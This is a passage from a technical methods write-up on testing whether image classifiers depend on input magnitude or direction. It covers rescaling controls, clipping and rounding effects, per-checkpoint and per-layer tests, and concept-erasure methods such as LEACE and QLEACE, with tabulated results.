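|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.12 | 89.10 | 67.62 | 75.37 |
| 0.25 | 87.07 | 67.10 | 19.86 | 66.72 |
| 0.1 | 79.52 | 24.16 | 4.16 | 47.27 |
| 0.01 | 16.34 | 10.00 | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.0001 | 10.28 | 10.00 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| Any of these, without biases | 88.27 | 89.02 | 67.33 | 73.82 |

When images are scaled by a factor of 0.0001, the logits of the networks without biases are 10,000 times smaller, but accuracy is the same to two decimal places. The images therefore lost no detail through rounding, so the networks with biases failed because of the scale itself. Their answers change with magnitude, and most end near chance accuracy, as one would expect if they assigned all dim images to the same class. That is different from using the norm to recognise a particular class.

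Rescaling the image is a more reliable test than using gradients. Euler's identity relates the gradient to the effect of a change in scale, but only a small change, and some software simplifies the gradient. In *ConwayNet*, for example, one version of the gradient treats the image's median and contrast as constants. In one check, this version gave −1.49 for the rate of change of a logit, when the true rate was −2.86.

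### Clipping, rounding and unfamiliar norms

Clipping changes an image's norm as well as its direction. Multiplying the toy image by 1.5 gives 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Clipping lowers the last value to 1, which reduces the squared norm from 2.70 to 2.26. The experimenter should measure the norm again after clipping and drop images whose norm misses the target, or feed the unclipped values to the network. Unclipped inputs give a clean test of the mathematics, but no camera could produce some of them.

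Saving the edited pictures as ordinary image files rounds their pixel values, which loses detail. Dimming to a tenth of the original brightness leaves about 26 of the 256 possible shades. To measure the effect of this loss, a tester can dim a picture, round it, and then multiply it back to its original norm. A pixel of 137 becomes 13.7 after dimming, 14 after rounding, and 140 after multiplying. If the network makes as many mistakes on these restored pictures as on the dim ones, the lost detail explains the mistakes, not the norm.

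Norms outside the range of the training data cause a different problem. In the study by Geng and colleagues, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 67.62% to 19.86% when images were scaled to a quarter of their original norm. Unless two classes' typical norms differ fourfold, this drop is little evidence of whether the network uses the norm to tell them apart. Target norms should therefore come from the middle 95% or so of the training images. Training on rescaled images widens the range of norms a network can handle but doesn't remove the limit. After such training, Geng and colleagues' networks with biases roughly matched the ones without biases for factors between 0.25 and 0.01, but still did poorly at 0.001 and below.

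Testing each direction at every norm only partly breaks the correlation between norm and content. A photograph taken in poor light often has more noise relative to its contrast. Rescaling brightens it but leaves that ratio unchanged, so the direction still contains some evidence that the scene was dark. The test measures the effect of the norm itself, and cues that usually accompany it count as part of the direction.

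### Repeating the test during training

To find out whether dependence on the norm grows late in training, the experimenter can save copies of the network during training and repeat the test on each, with the same images, target norms and control. Copies should be saved more often early in training. When Belrose and colleagues gave images of one class the statistics of another, the effect peaked at around 512 to 1,024 steps out of 65,536, so copies saved every 4,096 steps would have missed it. Saving at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 65,536 requires only 17 copies.

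Early in training, a network classifies few images correctly, so it is hard to choose which images to test. Using only images that every copy of the network gets right keeps the set constant but favours easy pictures. Choosing new images for each copy keeps more of the data, but the set then changes during training. If the two methods disagree, the apparent trend may come from how the images were selected. Logits also tend to grow as a network becomes more confident, so changes in the predicted class and shares of variance are easier to compare across training than raw logit differences.

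### Repeating the test in each layer

The same crossing works on the hidden activations. For images a and b of classes A and B, the experimenter replaces the activations h_a in one layer with

(‖h_b‖/‖h_a‖) h_a

and lets the remaining layers run. This tests the feature norm, so a second measurement is necessary to connect it with the image. It compares the direction of the hidden activations before and after rescaling the input. In a homogeneous network the cosine between them is 1 in every layer. If it is close to 1 up to the fifth layer and then falls, the biases start to turn a difference in magnitude into a difference in direction around there.

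At a given layer, one kind of edit may work while another has no effect. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, edited the hidden states of three language models while they answered questions such as which month comes four months after May. Edits that changed the representation of the starting month worked mainly in about the first two thirds of the layers, while edits based on the predicted answer worked mainly in the last third. In late layers, the angles between hidden states reflected how similar the models' predictions were and could be used to control them selectively, while the norms carried information largely unrelated to the predictions. These results may not hold for image classifiers. Language models of this type also normalise the hidden state just before the output, so rescaling it there can't change the answer.

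Comparing layers also requires edits of similar size. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) gave language models altered prompts, then moved the hidden state towards its value for the unaltered prompt by the same absolute distance in each of six layers. The average improvement in the logit margin rose from 0.023 at layer 40 to 0.465 at layer 54, then fell to 0.417 at layer 56. However, the layers didn't differ significantly in how many answers the edit corrected.

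Equal absolute changes in the feature norm are not always a fair comparison, because adding 1 increases a norm of 5 by 20% but a norm of 50 by only 2%. Also reporting results for equal ratios would show whether the ranking of layers depends on how the changes are matched.

### What concept erasure can add

Concept erasure edits data so that classifiers of a certain type can no longer predict a chosen property from it. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (short for least-squares concept erasure) for linear classifiers. The paper proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. Equal means are enough because a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if each image were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, all the replaced inputs are identical, so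 the classifier can only make a constant guess.

LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible average change to the data:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, P picks out the directions that separate the class means, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

LEACE can leave all of the norm's information about the class intact, because it removes only linear information and the squared norm is a quadratic function of the pixels. In the two-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues, both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE changes nothing and the norm still identifies every point's class.

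Erasing quadratic information requires giving the classes equal covariances as well as equal means. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives a method for this, QLEACE, which applies a different transformation to each class. On the two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, QLEACE would move all points to a radius of 1.15, making the classes indistinguishable.

With other data, the norm can still reveal an image's class after QLEACE because, as with grafting, only the classes' average squared norms have to match. For example, if every image of one class has a squared norm of 10, while half the images of the other have 5 and half have 15, both averages are 10 but the norm still identifies the class.

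Quirke and Belrose trained new networks on erased versions of three image collections. They measured how hard the data were to learn by the area under the curve of loss on held-out images against the number of training images, so a higher value means slower learning. These are the results for CIFAR-10 after standardising each pixel position and colour channel.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
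|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, an early convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made learning much harder for the fully connected network but far easier for ConvNeXt. Quirke and Belrose call the second effect backfiring. Valid pixel values fill a box, which QLEACE slants differently for each class, so a capable network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes. In their main CIFAR-10 runs, the loss of the ConvNeXt and Swin networks fell sharply after about 16 epochs and ended below the loss on unedited images. So success on QLEACE-edited data doesn't show that a network can learn without low-order statistics.

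The two alternatives avoid revealing the class in this way. ALF-QLEACE applies LEACE and then removes the directions in which the class covariances differ most, using the same transformation for every image. It would not help on the two spheres, because the covariances there differ equally in every direction and points on the outer sphere would still be 1.3 times longer in the remaining directions. The gradient-based method adjusts the pixels until the class means and covariances nearly match, while keeping the images close to the originals. ConvNeXt learned from these images almost as easily as from the originals, so it could learn the classes largely without differences in their average squared norm.

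Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic methods and consider LEACE reliable. They write in their conclusion that all the quadratic methods backfired, but in their detailed results they describe backfiring only for QLEACE.

For the norm alone, a simpler option is to rescale every image to the same norm. This removes all differences in norm, keeps each image's direction and treats all classes alike. Comparing a network trained on these images with one trained on the originals would show how much the norm helps, but not whether an existing network uses it.

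Erasure is also useful for checking what late layers retain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a property can be predictable from hidden features only because it is associated with the class. Suppose 70% of high-norm images and 30% of low-norm images show ships. Ranking every ship image above every other image then places a random high-norm image above a random low-norm one with a score of 0.70, where ties count as half and chance is 0.5. A late layer that scores 0.70 may therefore contain no information about the norm beyond what the class provides.

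The remedy is to measure the score separately within each class. He and colleagues did this for 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using features from four vision models. LEACE removed one attribute from the features as a whole, but that attribute was still detectable within groups that shared the other one. They also prove that when two attributes are associated, linear erasure can't remove one both overall and within groups without destroying the linear signal for the other. Erasing the norm from a late layer could therefore lower accuracy by removing content, even if the network never used the norm.

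### Results that would support or refute each claim

The three claims from the first section need different evidence. Below, "usual norms" means the range of norms in the training data. For all results, we assume that clipping and rounding are negligible.

| Claim | Support | Refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude changes confidence | Rescaling within the usual norms changes the probability of the predicted class | The probabilities stay the same over the whole range |
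| Magnitude changes the class | Rescaling within the usual norms changes the predicted class of some images, and does so again in retrained networks | No image changes class, as in a homogeneous network |
| Magnitude matters more than content | With A's direction and B's norm, more images move to B, after subtracting the control, than stay with A | More images stay with A, even when the norms of A and B hardly overlap |

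In the invented example, 130 of the 1,000 images changed class. All 130 support the claim that magnitude can change the class, because the test changed nothing else. The control also changes magnitude, so it doesn't affect this claim. It is needed to test the claim that magnitude outweighs content, which depends on comparing 5 images with 870. The example clearly refutes that claim for these two classes.

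Some results would be inconclusive. If 300 images stayed with A, 200 moved to B after subtracting the control and most of the rest went to other classes, rescaling would have disrupted recognition, but the norm would not have determined the prediction. Testing one pair of classes also can't settle the general hypothesis. Confirming it would require the same result for most pairs whose norms differ and in several kinds of network.

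If the training reading is right, the share of images that move to B should grow towards the last saved copies of the network and end up larger than the share that stay with A. A share that peaks early and then shrinks would be evidence against this reading. If the depth reading is right, replacing the feature norm in a late layer should move predictions to B more often than it leaves them with A, and the feature norm should rise and fall with the norm of the image. If replacing the feature norm moves predictions but the feature norm does not follow the image norm, the late layers depend on a magnitude, but the network could be computing that magnitude from the content.
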